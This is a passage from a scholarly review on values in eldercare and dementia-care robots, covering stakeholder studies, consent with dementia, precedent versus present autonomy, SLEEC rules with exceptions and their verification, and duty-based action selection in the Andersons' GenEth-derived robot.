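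In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate someone who refused therapy before accepting the refusal. One therapist said that she and her colleagues always try at least twice, and that knowing whether two more sentences are worthwhile takes a human sense of the situation. The groups disagreed more sharply about whether residents should return to their rooms alone. Some residents preferred to do so. One did not want to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. A caregiver said that safety comes first because some residents cannot judge the danger and staff may be unable to find them afterwards, a concern that is partly about the staff's own time.

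The researchers suggest that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff. The groups did not agree on this solution, and it leaves the dispute to whoever receives the message. A caregiver who thinks a resident should not walk alone will probably fetch him.

People can endorse the same value and still want opposite behaviour from a robot. Residents associated respect with recognition of their rights and decisions, whereas two relatives wanted a polite robot with some authority, so that residents would follow it. Relatives also had interests of their own, and all three disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family, although residents seemed willing to share their hobbies and former jobs. One resident was convinced that the robot would keep whatever he told it confidential, but caregivers wanted reports on residents' physical and mental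 condition.

In the ACCOMPANY groups, paid carers were generally the least willing to give way to the older person. One would have told Louis that they could no longer support him at home without fall alerts. The carers also pointed out that they had to divide their time fairly among clients. Staff can also disagree among themselves. In a Korean study of monitoring dilemmas, medical staff had more concerns about filming than caregivers did.

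The choice of participants can hide such conflicts. *Values of welfare technologies*, which covers policy documents and interviews with Swedish eldercare staff, reports few value conflicts. Interviews with the older people might have revealed more. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, only children who cared for their parents from afar put their parents' health and safety first and weighed other concerns against them. If designers let such a son or daughter speak for the parent, the robot may be more protective than the parent would like. Selectable value profiles could accommodate some of these differences, but someone else would have to choose the profile for a resident who can't.

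### Opinions about imagined robots

Marie's story illustrates a weakness of studying values through vignettes. She tells the nurse one thing and does another, and a real patient like her might well tell a focus group that she would follow the robot's suggestions. Vignettes let researchers put the same dilemma to groups in three countries and learn how people justify a choice, but they do not show how anyone would behave after a month with the robot.

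The values that stories bring out also depend on who writes the stories. Draper and Sorell acknowledge that they wrote theirs to bring out tensions between values they had already chosen, which almost certainly biased the results. A story about a robot that expressed affection might have produced other values. The project's intended user was also cognitively able, so the priority that participants gave to autonomy cannot be assumed to apply on a dementia ward.

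The Swiss researchers came closer to real use. In a 90-minute focus group, three residents accompanied by a caregiver watched an actual robot demonstrate possible interactions and said what they preferred. Researchers can learn from such a session that a greeting is too abrupt, but not whether a resident would follow the robot down the corridor on a bad morning. The strength of the German interviews is that people described hospital stays and care they had experienced, although the devices were still hypothetical.

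Opinions about how other people will react are even weaker evidence. Informal and paid carers in ACCOMPANY expected older people to have difficulty accepting a robot, but the older people's groups did not question its presence and discussed which of its actions they would like or dislike. To learn about behaviour, researchers need to watch people use a robot for weeks and record when they refuse it or switch it off. They still need to interview people, because a log of refusals does not include the reasons.

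### How people with dementia can take part

Köhler argues that interviews suit people with memory problems better than questionnaires, because a trained interviewer can respond when someone loses a word, stops paying attention or forgets something. In the navigation study, pictures of a phone, a tablet, a watch and several map layouts made it easier for people to choose. In all three studies, participants or their legal representatives gave informed consent, and the researchers checked during the conversation that people wanted to continue.

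Both interview studies required a score of at least 15 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and thinking, which excludes most people with severe dementia. The two people with dementia in the later discussions joined an online focus group instead of the in-person event, because the researchers wanted to protect them from infection during the pandemic.

When someone cannot give informed consent, researchers can still look for assent, a willingness to take part shown in words or behaviour. Assent does not replace the legal safeguards. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act requires researchers to consult someone such as a relative or friend about what the person would want. They must also stop anything the person appears to object to, unless it is meant to protect them from harm or relieve pain or discomfort. If the person indicates in any way that they want to leave the study, the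 researchers must withdraw them.

The nursing researcher Jan Dewing developed process consent (2007), a method in which researchers seek agreement again at each meeting and keep checking for it. They first learn from people who know the participant how she usually shows pleasure or unease. In a robot trial, she might refuse by turning her head away, gripping the chair, pushing the robot's arm or leaving the room. Sitting still is not enough to show assent, because frightened people sometimes freeze. Someone who knows her should be present and able to stop the robot, since its sensors may miss a change that her carer would recognise.

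A patient's proxy may have to give permission and describe what the patient values, but the same relative is not always the best person to do both. A daughter may have the legal authority to sign the form, while a night nurse knows that the patient hates having anyone behind her. It helps to ask a proxy what the patient has enjoyed or refused, and to ask separately what the proxy wants. Otherwise, designers may treat a relative's wish for reassurance as the patient's own need for safety.

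### Earlier wishes and present wishes

Some ACCOMPANY participants thought users should keep to what they had agreed before the robot arrived. In their view, if Marie chose to have the robot, she ought to pay it some attention. Draper and Sorell build on this view by proposing an individual agreement that includes a trial period and gives the user a say over who receives the data. Repeated failure to keep to the agreement would lead to an interview about removing the robot. The proposal assumes that the person who made the agreement can still remember and reconsider it. Someone with dementia may lose both abilities, and her present wishes may contradict her earlier ones.

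In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave priority to a person's earlier wishes. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying food or music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole by her own standards. In his view, autonomy protects the ability to shape a life according to one's own character and convictions. A person with advanced dementia has lost this ability, so the decisions she made while she had it keep their authority. Dworkin called this precedent autonomy.

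Dworkin's main example was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin imagined that she had once signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He accepted that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but maintained that doing so would violate her autonomy.

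In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that many people take life as it comes and have no overall plan for it. She added that healthy people know little about living with dementia and cannot revise their instructions once they have it. She also questioned whether the earlier person's choices still bind someone whose memory and character have changed so much. Dresser would protect the welfare of the patient as she is now, so a contented Margo should get her antibiotics.

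Suppose a retired teacher writes, early in her dementia, that no machine is ever to wash her, because she believes a decent life includes being cared for by people. Three years later she fights her carers in the bathroom but hums while a robot rinses her back. On Dworkin's view, the robot should stay out, because her humming is evidence of pleasure, and pleasure does not cancel her conviction. On Dresser's view, the robot could continue as long as she was calm.

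The two views sometimes agree. If the teacher once bought a robot cat because she liked gadgets and now pushes it away, both views would probably support removing it, since a taste for gadgets is hardly a critical interest. A robot's settings should therefore record both what a person wanted and why.

Dresser's view is more convincing for most everyday behaviour. Washing, for example, happens repeatedly, the person's distress is visible, and forcing her to accept help is itself harmful. Her earlier wishes deserve more weight in matters she can no longer perceive, such as whether a company keeps video of her. The Mental Capacity Act does not settle the dispute because it does not rank past and present wishes.

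In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned an assumption in Dworkin's argument. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not just want them, even when they no longer grasp their life as a whole. A man who protests because he is ashamed to be seen undressed is expressing a value, and a robot should not treat his protest as mere agitation.

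### Autonomy and relationships

Dworkin and Dresser disagree about which of a person's wishes should count, but both largely treat them as an individual's own. Feminist philosophers, including several contributors to Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's *Relational Autonomy* (2000), criticise the ideal of a self-sufficient person who decides alone. People learn from others how to make decisions and often need help carrying them out. On a modest version of this view, relationships help or hinder autonomy, while on a stronger one, the right kind of relationships are part of being autonomous. A woman who asks her husband which coat she usually likes is still making her own choice.

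If autonomy is individual choice, Marie's robot respects it by leaving her in her chair when she says no. On a relational account, her reason for refusing also matters. She is afraid of falling, and might want to go to the window if someone were beside her. Draper and Sorell make a similar distinction when they discuss coaxing. Offering an arm to someone who is afraid of tripping takes her reason seriously, but offering to get wet with someone who dislikes walking in the rain treats her like a stubborn child. They suspect that a robot's "let's do it together" may always be patronising, because the robot cannot appreciate the purpose of the walk. A robot could still ask Marie what puts her off and, if she agrees, pass her answer on to the nurse.

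Relational autonomy can also become an excuse for pressure. Louis's family may describe their own peace of mind as part of what is good for him, and a carer may call it negotiation when he must accept alerts or lose his help at home. He depends on these people, which gives them a legitimate say but also makes it hard for him to refuse. One safeguard would be to let him discuss the robot's settings with someone who neither provides his care nor stands to inherit his money.

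## Writing values as rules with exceptions

When designers ask patients, relatives and staff what they want, the answers may be too indefinite for a robot to follow, such as "give her privacy, but don't upset her". In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) propose writing rules with built-in exceptions. They call these SLEEC rules because they draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless ...". The "unless" part, called a defeater, cancels or replaces the normal response.

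The example is a robot, still under development, that helps someone dress at home. It has moving arms, cameras, a voice and a touch screen, and the user wears a smart watch that detects falls. The robot can also control the lights and curtains and call a remote support team.

Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to write the rules together rather than leave them to the robot, because machines are still poor at resolving dilemmas that depend heavily on context. They also don't expect to build empathy into the robot, so it has to come from the people who write the rules.

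### From principles to a first draft

The group begins by listing the principles that matter for this robot in this place. Townsend and colleagues start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs and not harming others. They do not rank these duties in advance. They add principles from law, professional codes, religious texts and local custom. The relevant principles for the dressing robot include benefiting the user, not harming her, and respecting her autonomy and privacy.

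Next, the group lists what the robot can sense and do, because a robot with no camera can't follow a rule about facial expressions. It also gives each principle a "proxy", something the robot can act on. For instance, obtaining the user's assent is a proxy for respecting her autonomy. Matching proxies to abilities produces draft rules, such as "when the robot cannot find a garment, it tells the user". Another draft rule has the robot call the support team by video when the user is distressed and fully dressed. The clothing condition protects her privacy, and the robot also has a voice-only line for when she is not fully dressed.

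The group then looks for ways each draft rule could harm one of the principles. When two principles call for actions that the robot cannot both perform, the group uses judgement to decide which matters more in that situation, whereas other methods weigh values numerically. It writes the decision into the rule as an exception, notes which values gain and which lose, and checks the new version for further problems. It stops when another round would not make anyone more confident in the rule.

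### The curtain rule

Townsend and colleagues work through one rule in full. In the draft, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects her autonomy, but if she asks while being dressed, she may have nothing on, and people outside could see her. The group therefore adds an exception for when she is undressed. The robot then leaves the curtains closed and tells her why.

When they examine the new version, they find that the refusal could upset her badly. They rate this harm as severe and add a further exception that the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed.

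| Clause | What the robot does | Values served | Values that lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks | Opens the curtains | Autonomy | Privacy, if she is undressed |
| Unless she is undressed | Keeps them closed and explains | Privacy, explainability | Autonomy, psychological health |
| Unless she is highly distressed | Opens them | Psychological health, autonomy | Privacy |

Both exceptions are open to dispute. If a woman's privacy means control over who sees her, she exercises that control when she knows she is undressed and asks anyway, and the robot overrules her to protect her privacy. The refusal makes more sense if she may have forgotten that she is undressed. The robot could allow for both possibilities by telling her she is undressed and asking whether to go ahead. Since it dresses people, it could also offer her a dressing gown. The distress exception has the awkward effect of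 favouring people who shout over those who give in quietly.

Townsend and colleagues expect further exceptions. At night with the lights off, for example, the robot could open the curtains without exposing anyone. Under another of their rules, the robot closes the curtains before dressing someone, unless the room is on the third floor or higher. That exception would work in a house on a hill but not on a hospital ward that faces another wing.

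### What "unless" means

In ordinary speech, "the robot opens the curtains unless she is undressed" suggests that the robot keeps them closed if she is undressed. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that this suggestion is not part of the sentence's meaning. They compare it with "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", to which a speaker can add, without contradiction, that Ana may join remotely from Rome. They follow the logician W. V. O. Quine in reading "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens when B is true.

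An engineer who programmed the everyday reading would make the curtain rule contradict itself. If the user was both undressed and highly distressed, the robot would have to keep the curtains closed and also open them. On Quine's reading, the instructions after "in which case" settle what "unless" leaves open, and the rule breaks down into separate statements:

- If she asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
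- If she asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and say why.
- If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

In general, a rule has conditions C₀, C₁, ... Cₙ and matching responses O₀, O₁, ... Oₙ. The robot must give response Oᵢ when C₀ through Cᵢ are all true and Cᵢ₊₁ is false. If all the conditions are true, it must give Oₙ. A rule that ended at "unless she is undressed", with no response for that case, would allow the robot either to open the curtains or to leave them closed.

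When a rule has several exceptions, the robot's behaviour can also depend on how they are nested. For Troquard and colleagues, each exception qualifies the one before it, so the robot considers distress only if the user is undressed. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) instead let the outermost exception whose condition is true determine the response. Both conventions lead to the same behaviour in the curtain example.

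People can agree on the wording of a rule and still expect different behaviour if they group its exceptions differently. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso et al., 2024) lists such a rule for DAISY, a robot for assessing patients in emergency departments: DAISY must not examine patients of a certain religion, unless the patient directs otherwise, unless there is a medical emergency. If such a patient collapses before she can direct anything, the rule can be read in two ways. On one reading, the emergency exception applies to the whole rule, so the ban is lifted. On the other, it applies only to the exception for the patient's direction, so the emergency has no effect until she has given one, and DAISY must not examine her. Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that the clauses could be bracketed the other way.

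Troquard and colleagues ran the curtain rule in two standard logic-programming systems, Prolog and Answer Set Programming, and got the right response in each situation they tried, but they did not test it on a robot. Their programs treat anything unrecorded as false. If the robot's camera fails and nothing records the user as dressed, the program treats her as undressed, which protects her privacy. But if the distress detector fails, the program treats her as calm and the curtains stay closed even if she is distressed.

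### A rule language and the ALMI robot

Researchers at York and Toronto write rules in a small language, close to English, so that software can check them. A rule begins with "when" and an event, sometimes with a condition, and continues with "then" and a response. "Within" sets a time limit, "unless" introduces an exception, and "otherwise" introduces a fallback for when the robot misses its deadline. In Feng and colleagues' example, a robot must examine a patient within 30 minutes, and otherwise visit the patient within another five. Event names begin with a capital letter. Names that begin with a small letter are measures, facts the robot can look up at any moment, such as whether the user is busy.

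Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the language with ALMI, a prototype assistant for people at home with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It is a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm made by PAL Robotics. The project chose two uses together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. ALMI helps to cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and giving reminders, and it calls for help after a fall or a fire. One of its rules, in the original notation, is:

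`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

The table gives this rule (R1) and two others in plain words.

| Rule | When | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is the user's mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is busy, remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

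R3 uses the person's assent as a proxy for autonomy. The mealtime rule came from concern for the user's welfare, because people with cognitive impairments may forget to eat. The exception lets them finish what they are doing, but "remind them later" has no time limit, so a robot could put off lunch until the evening without breaking the rule.

### Finding faults in a set of rules

Each rule may look sensible alone and still cause trouble in combination with others, especially when a lawyer wrote one and a nurse another. Feng and colleagues distinguish five faults:

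- **Vacuous conflict:** triggering a rule always leads to breaking some rule, for example when one rule requires a call after every fall and another forbids it.
- **Situational conflict:** rules clash only after a certain sequence of events.
- **Redundancy:** a rule adds nothing because others already imply it.
- **Insufficiency:** the robot can obey every rule and still do something that the group wanted to prevent.
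- **Over-restrictiveness:** the robot cannot obey every rule and also do its job.

There are two main kinds of checker. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) presents a framework that translates the rules into a mathematical notation in which time advances in ticks. A program then compares the rules in pairs for conflicts and redundancy. The framework can also test whether a model of the robot's design obeys the rules, and the paper applies it to a firefighting drone and a dressing robot. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) is a tutorial that uses a dressing robot to explain the process from eliciting rules to checking the design.

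The other kind examines the whole set of rules at once. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns the rules into logical formulas and searches for a course of events that satisfies them. To test whether the rules are insufficient, it looks for a course of events in which the robot obeys every rule and the unwanted outcome still happens. To test whether a rule is redundant, it looks for one in which the robot breaks that rule but obeys all the others. If none exists, the rule is redundant.

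#### Two repairs to ALMI's rules

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and half a minute later the smoke alarm sounds. R2 requires ALMI to call emergency support within two minutes of the alarm, but R3 forbids any call until four minutes after the fall, so ALMI has to break one of these rules. The pairwise checker finds this situational conflict, and Calinescu and colleagues suggest reducing the ban to one minute. Even if the alarm and the fall coincide, ALMI then has a minute left to make the call.

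The repair removes the contradiction, but it also lets ALMI call against the person's wishes after a minute, even if there is no fire. A longer ban with an explicit exception for smoke would resolve the same conflict and give more weight to autonomy. The checker can confirm that either version is consistent, but people have to choose between them.

The whole-set checker finds a more serious problem, which is that R3 forbids ALMI to call for help when a person is unconscious, because they cannot assent. The rules are over-restrictive because they defeat the purpose of the fall alarm for the person who needs help most. Calinescu and colleagues change R3 so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. ALMI therefore needs a new ability to check whether the person is responsive. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use its sensors to look for a response.

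A robot's design can violate even good rules. In another example, the engineers mistakenly let ALMI finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The user falls while ALMI is fetching ingredients, and ALMI abandons the errand too late to call for help within the permitted four minutes. The design checker finds the violation and lists the events that led to it.

#### What happened when experts used the checkers

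Kolyakov and colleagues worked with eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist, a psychologist and a doctor. They wrote 233 rules for various systems, and the tool found 40 faults. Consistency problems are evidently common even among careful people. The participants struggled with the tool, which did not point out typing errors and included too much irrelevant detail in its explanations. It listed the value of every measure at every moment, and past case studies had an average of 25 measures.

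The researchers shortened the explanations and tried the new version with four people. All four understood and resolved faults faster than with the old version. But each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new one also completed words automatically, so the study doesn't show how much the shorter explanations helped. The tool also listed rules that might need changing to fix insufficiency. The list helped when it had only a few rules, but with more than four it was no more useful to participants than reading the whole set.

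### Language models as assistants

The checkers treat the names of events as labels without meaning. Suppose one rule tells a robot to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another tells it to send the user a warning. A person sees that a muted robot cannot warn anybody, but the checker finds no conflict. Feng and colleagues use a large language model to supply this kind of common knowledge. The model proposes relations between events, such as that two cannot happen together or that one always comes before the other. GPT-4 correctly identified the conflict between muting and warning.

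In early trials the models also over-generalised, reported relations that did not exist, and gave artificial confidence scores that changed from one attempt to the next. Feng and colleagues added examples to the instructions and made the model justify each answer before giving it. A separate program then works out what the proposed relations imply and discards some until no contradiction remains. The program cannot catch a false relation that is consistent with the others, so the people who wrote the rules check the remaining ones. In trials with five non-technical participants, the process took one to three rounds. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current models.

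A language model can also explain a fault that the checker has found. The pairwise checker reports a conflict as a string of events and clock ticks, which means little to an ethicist. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, describe a tool that turns this output into a short story about what goes wrong and suggests two repairs. They gave two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology 25 minutes to fix deliberate faults in a set of rules. With the tool, one group fixed all four faults in ALMI's rules in 12.5 minutes, and the other fixed all four in a forest drone's rules in 25 minutes. The groups then swapped systems and worked without the tool, and each fixed two of the four faults before time ran out.

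These results are promising but come from only two groups, both of which used the tool first, so tiredness may have slowed the unaided attempts. Participants found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with incorrect syntax in the suggestions. Syntax errors are easy to notice because the checker rejects the rule. A suggestion to delete one of two conflicting rules is more dangerous, because the remaining rules are consistent and pass the check even if the deleted rule was the only one that protected the user's privacy.

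### Matters of degree

"Undressed" and "highly distressed" are matters of degree, but the curtain rule treats each as either true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. It also replaces "unless" with "if ... then ... else", which avoids disputes about what "unless" means.

In one version, the user decides how much each kind of garment counts towards being dressed. For example, a top might score 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a nightgown 0.8 and a dress 1, with a total of at least 0.8 counting as dressed. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot may open the curtains. Someone wearing one sock and a hat scores 0.23 and counts as undressed. This allows for differences between people and cultures, because a woman who would hate being seen in a nightgown can score it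 lower.

The robot estimates distress from the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It first works out how far each reading belongs to categories such as "medium" or "high". A table of rules then links combinations of categories to low, medium or high distress, which have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An old person whose readings are all high, for example, has high distress. Each rule gets a weight wᵢ equal to its worst-fitting reading, and the final score is a weighted average of the rules' distress values Dᵢ:

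D\* = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If the distress score is above 0.6, the robot treats the person as highly distressed and opens the curtains even if she is undressed. In the worked example, the woman's score is 0.635. The formula would give the same score if medium distress had 55% of the weight and high distress had the other 45%. The robot's decision therefore depends on the threshold as well as the measurements. If the threshold were 0.65, her curtains would stay closed.

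Assadi and Inverardi give only this example, and they do not show the full arithmetic or report a trial on a robot or with people. Their choice of signs is also doubtful. A fever can raise both temperature and heart rate in a calm patient, and some heart medicines keep the pulse slow even when a patient is terrified. Fuzzy logic can represent how high a heart rate is, but it cannot identify the cause. The garment scores are more convincing because the user sets them herself.

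### Enforcing and changing rules while the robot runs

A robot that learns from data may not follow rules that its designers only wrote down. Calinescu and colleagues therefore use the rules in both training and operation. The training data include labelled examples of obeying and breaking the rules, such as falls where the person did or did not assent to help. During operation, a separate layer of software, called guardrails, monitors events and blocks any action that a rule forbids. If a person who has fallen refuses help, the guardrails block the emergency call unless a smoke alarm is sounding.

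Because the guardrails are separate from the rest of the robot's software, staff could change a rule without retraining the whole robot, for example if a patient withdrew consent or a hospital changed its emergency procedure. The robot can also adapt to a situation without any change to its rules. ALMI, for example, postpones a reminder when the user is busy. Calinescu and colleagues describe this design for ALMI but report no measurements of how well the guardrails work.

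In their account, the guardrail blocks the call unless the person assents, which omits the check for responsiveness they had just added to R3. This is probably only shorthand, but a robot programmed from that sentence would again leave an unconscious person without help. Generating guardrails directly from the checked rules is safer.

Building a robot that adjusts its own rules to each user remains an open problem. Human carers learn a new patient's preferences as they work, but a robot that changed its rules this way could lose the guarantees that came from checking them beforehand. Someone also has to decide how often the robot should ask for consent again, since its sensors update many times a second while a person's consent may hold for days or weeks. Asking before every action would be unbearable, but a person with dementia may forget within days what they agreed to.

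### Where rules fall short

The checkers assume that measures such as "distressed" and "assents" are accurate. If a detector missed one in five distressed people, the curtain rule would still pass every consistency test, but the robot would keep the curtains closed for the people the detector missed. On a dementia ward, these might well be people who show distress in unusual ways.

Calinescu and colleagues accept that inferring a person's intentions reliably takes a lot of computing power, and suggest testing the robot in detailed simulations of its surroundings. They also want a project to stop if the robot cannot acquire the abilities its rules require, and count cancellation as a good outcome. This principle is sound, but a team can apply it only if it has measured how often the sensors are wrong with the patients concerned.

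Rules also fail in situations that nobody thought of. For example, the user might share a room with someone who has just had eye surgery and cannot bear the light. Under the curtain rule, the robot would still open the curtains. Townsend and colleagues concede that rules have this limit, citing Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that no set of rules could cover every conceivable circumstance. They reply that a rule with every possible exception would be too long to learn or use, and that people can add exceptions to their rules as they discover new cases. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does little to protect the roommate the first time the problem arises, so a robot also needs a safe response, such as calling a nurse, for when its rules don't fit.

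A consistent set of rules can still be wrong. Under the repaired R3, a man who has hit his head in a fall can tell ALMI that he is fine and wants no help. The rules then forbid ALMI to call for one minute. After that, they allow a call but do not require one, and they do not require ALMI to ask him again, so he could be left on the floor all night without ALMI breaking a rule. R3 also applies whether or not he has the capacity to refuse help, although ALMI is for people with cognitive impairments. The whole-set checker could find this gap only if someone had listed "left on the floor for hours" as an outcome to prevent.

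A robot's rules can become wrong when it moves to a different setting. At home, asking the person before calling emergency support protects them from unwanted strangers at the door. On an acute ward, a nurse is nearby and already responsible for the patient, so the robot should call the nurse after any fall without asking first. Similarly, a rule that allows the robot to open an exit door could be harmless in a rehabilitation unit but unsafe on a dementia ward.

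Townsend and colleagues call their method a first attempt and a proof of concept, and do not claim that it produces the correct moral answer. They say that a few rules about privacy cannot capture everything privacy involves. Discussion may reveal deeper disagreement than expected, and some conflicts may have no solution. In their view, consulting the people affected makes the rules legitimate. Much therefore depends on who takes part. If residents with advanced dementia are absent when the group decides how much distress outweighs privacy, the rule will reflect what staff and relatives think they can bear.

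## Choosing an action when values conflict

A SLEEC rule records how a group of people settled a conflict they had foreseen. If no rule covers a conflict, a robot can call a nurse, or it can compare its possible actions and take the best one. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute designed an eldercare robot that makes such comparisons all the time, even to decide when to recharge. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated version and a physical prototype, which was a small humanoid robot called Nao.

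### Scoring actions by duty

Like Townsend and colleagues, the robot's designers start from W. D. Ross's idea of basic duties, each of which binds unless another overrides it. The slides *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) list seven duties: honour commitments, stay ready for use, minimise harm to the patient, do good to the patient, avoid long spells without interaction, respect autonomy and prevent immobility. The robot can take six actions: charge its battery, remind a patient to take medicine, engage with a patient, warn a patient, notify an overseer or seek a task.

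Each action gets a score for each duty. A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, a negative number means it violates it, and 0 means neither. The scores depend on ten things the robot can perceive, such as a low battery, a due reminder, a refusal or an ignored warning. The slides include one filled-in example. The table leaves out three duties that score 0 for every action at that moment.

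| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind by using a "principle", a test that takes any two actions and determines whether the first is ethically preferable. Adding up each action's scores would not have led to this choice, because reminding, charging and seeking a task all total −1. As Anderson, Anderson and Berenz explain in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, the robot sorts its actions with this test and carries out the top-ranked one. When the battery runs down or a patient refuses something, the scores change and the robot sorts again.

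### One refused tablet

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give the principle for a narrower choice, whether the robot should notify an overseer when a patient has refused medicine. Three duties apply: minimise harm (scored from −1 to +1), maximise benefit (−2 to +2) and respect autonomy (−1 to +1).

Suppose a care home resident who has decision-making capacity refuses a tablet for mild hay fever. On another day, the resident refuses a tablet that prevents seizures and is dangerous to miss. The scores below are illustrative, except for the harm and autonomy scores for the seizure tablet, which match an example in the paper.

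| Case and action | Minimise harm | Maximise benefit | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay fever: notify | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Hay fever: accept the refusal | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **+2** | **−2** |
| Seizures: notify | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Seizures: accept the refusal | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Difference** | **+2** | **+2** | **−2** |

The principle looks only at the differences, written Δ. A positive Δharm means that the first action does better at minimising harm. The first action is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

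- Δharm ≥ 1
- Δbenefit ≥ 3
- Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

For the hay fever tablet, notifying a nurse fails all three conditions. The difference in benefit is too small for the second, and the loss of autonomy is too large for the third. When accepting the refusal is compared with notifying instead, the differences are 0, −2 and +2, which meet the third condition, so the robot accepts the refusal. For the seizure tablet, notifying meets the first condition and accepting meets none, so the robot notifies a nurse.

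Anderson and Anderson also imagine an afternoon in which a robot, ETHEL, reminds a resident who is deep in conversation to take a medicine that keeps him comfortable. He says he will take it later, and the robot accepts. A doctor has indicated that he will be in much pain if he also misses the next reminder. When he ignores that one, the robot explains the problem, gets no answer and fetches a nurse. The robot never tries to make him take the tablet, so he can still refuse it, but the nurse will know that he has.

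None of the three duties covers capacity. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* stresses that designers need to recognise when someone lacks the abilities to make a sound decision, but this robot could account for that only through the autonomy scores. Suppose the resident with hay fever doesn't understand what the tablet is for, so both actions score 0 for autonomy. Notifying is then better for benefit and no worse for anything else. Yet the third condition holds whichever action comes first, so the two count as equally preferable and the robot could do either, even though most nurses would want to be notified.

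### Learning the principle from cases

The principle comes from a program called GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). An ethicist enters cases, states which of two actions is preferable in each, and scores the features that matter. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical conditions to fit the examples. These conditions must hold for every preferred action and for no rejected one.

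The two refusals illustrate the method. GenEth starts with a principle so permissive that every action passes. The ethicist enters the hay fever case, in which accepting is right, so notifying (0, +2, −2) has to fail. The program makes it fail by raising the minimum for Δautonomy to −1. Then the ethicist enters the seizure case, in which notifying is right. The new minimum rules out notifying, because its Δautonomy is −2, but allows accepting. The program therefore adds a minimum of −1 for Δharm, which rules out accepting, and a separate condition, Δharm ≥ 1, which allows notifying. These two cases produce most of the published principle. Further cases with a great deal of benefit at stake could supply the rest.

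GenEth also detects when an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. The program then requires either a new feature that distinguishes the cases or a finer scale for an existing one. Capacity could become part of the principle this way, but someone would have to enter two refusals that differ only in the patient's understanding and judge them differently.

Anderson and Anderson used separate conditions instead of giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results, because they had formally proved in earlier work that such weights can't capture the relationships between duties. Separate conditions are also easier to explain. A nurse who asks why the robot fetched her can learn which condition applied and which cases it came from.

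To test the results, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and at least three of the five agreed with it on every question. However, one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 (85%). Also, 60% of the questions repeated cases the program had learned from.

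The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Residents and staff in the Swiss nursing home were divided over much the same question. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, and expect consensus in most areas where robots will work. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues are less confident that people will agree on a moral theory, so their robot draws on cases from several theories.

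### Priorities that change while the robot works

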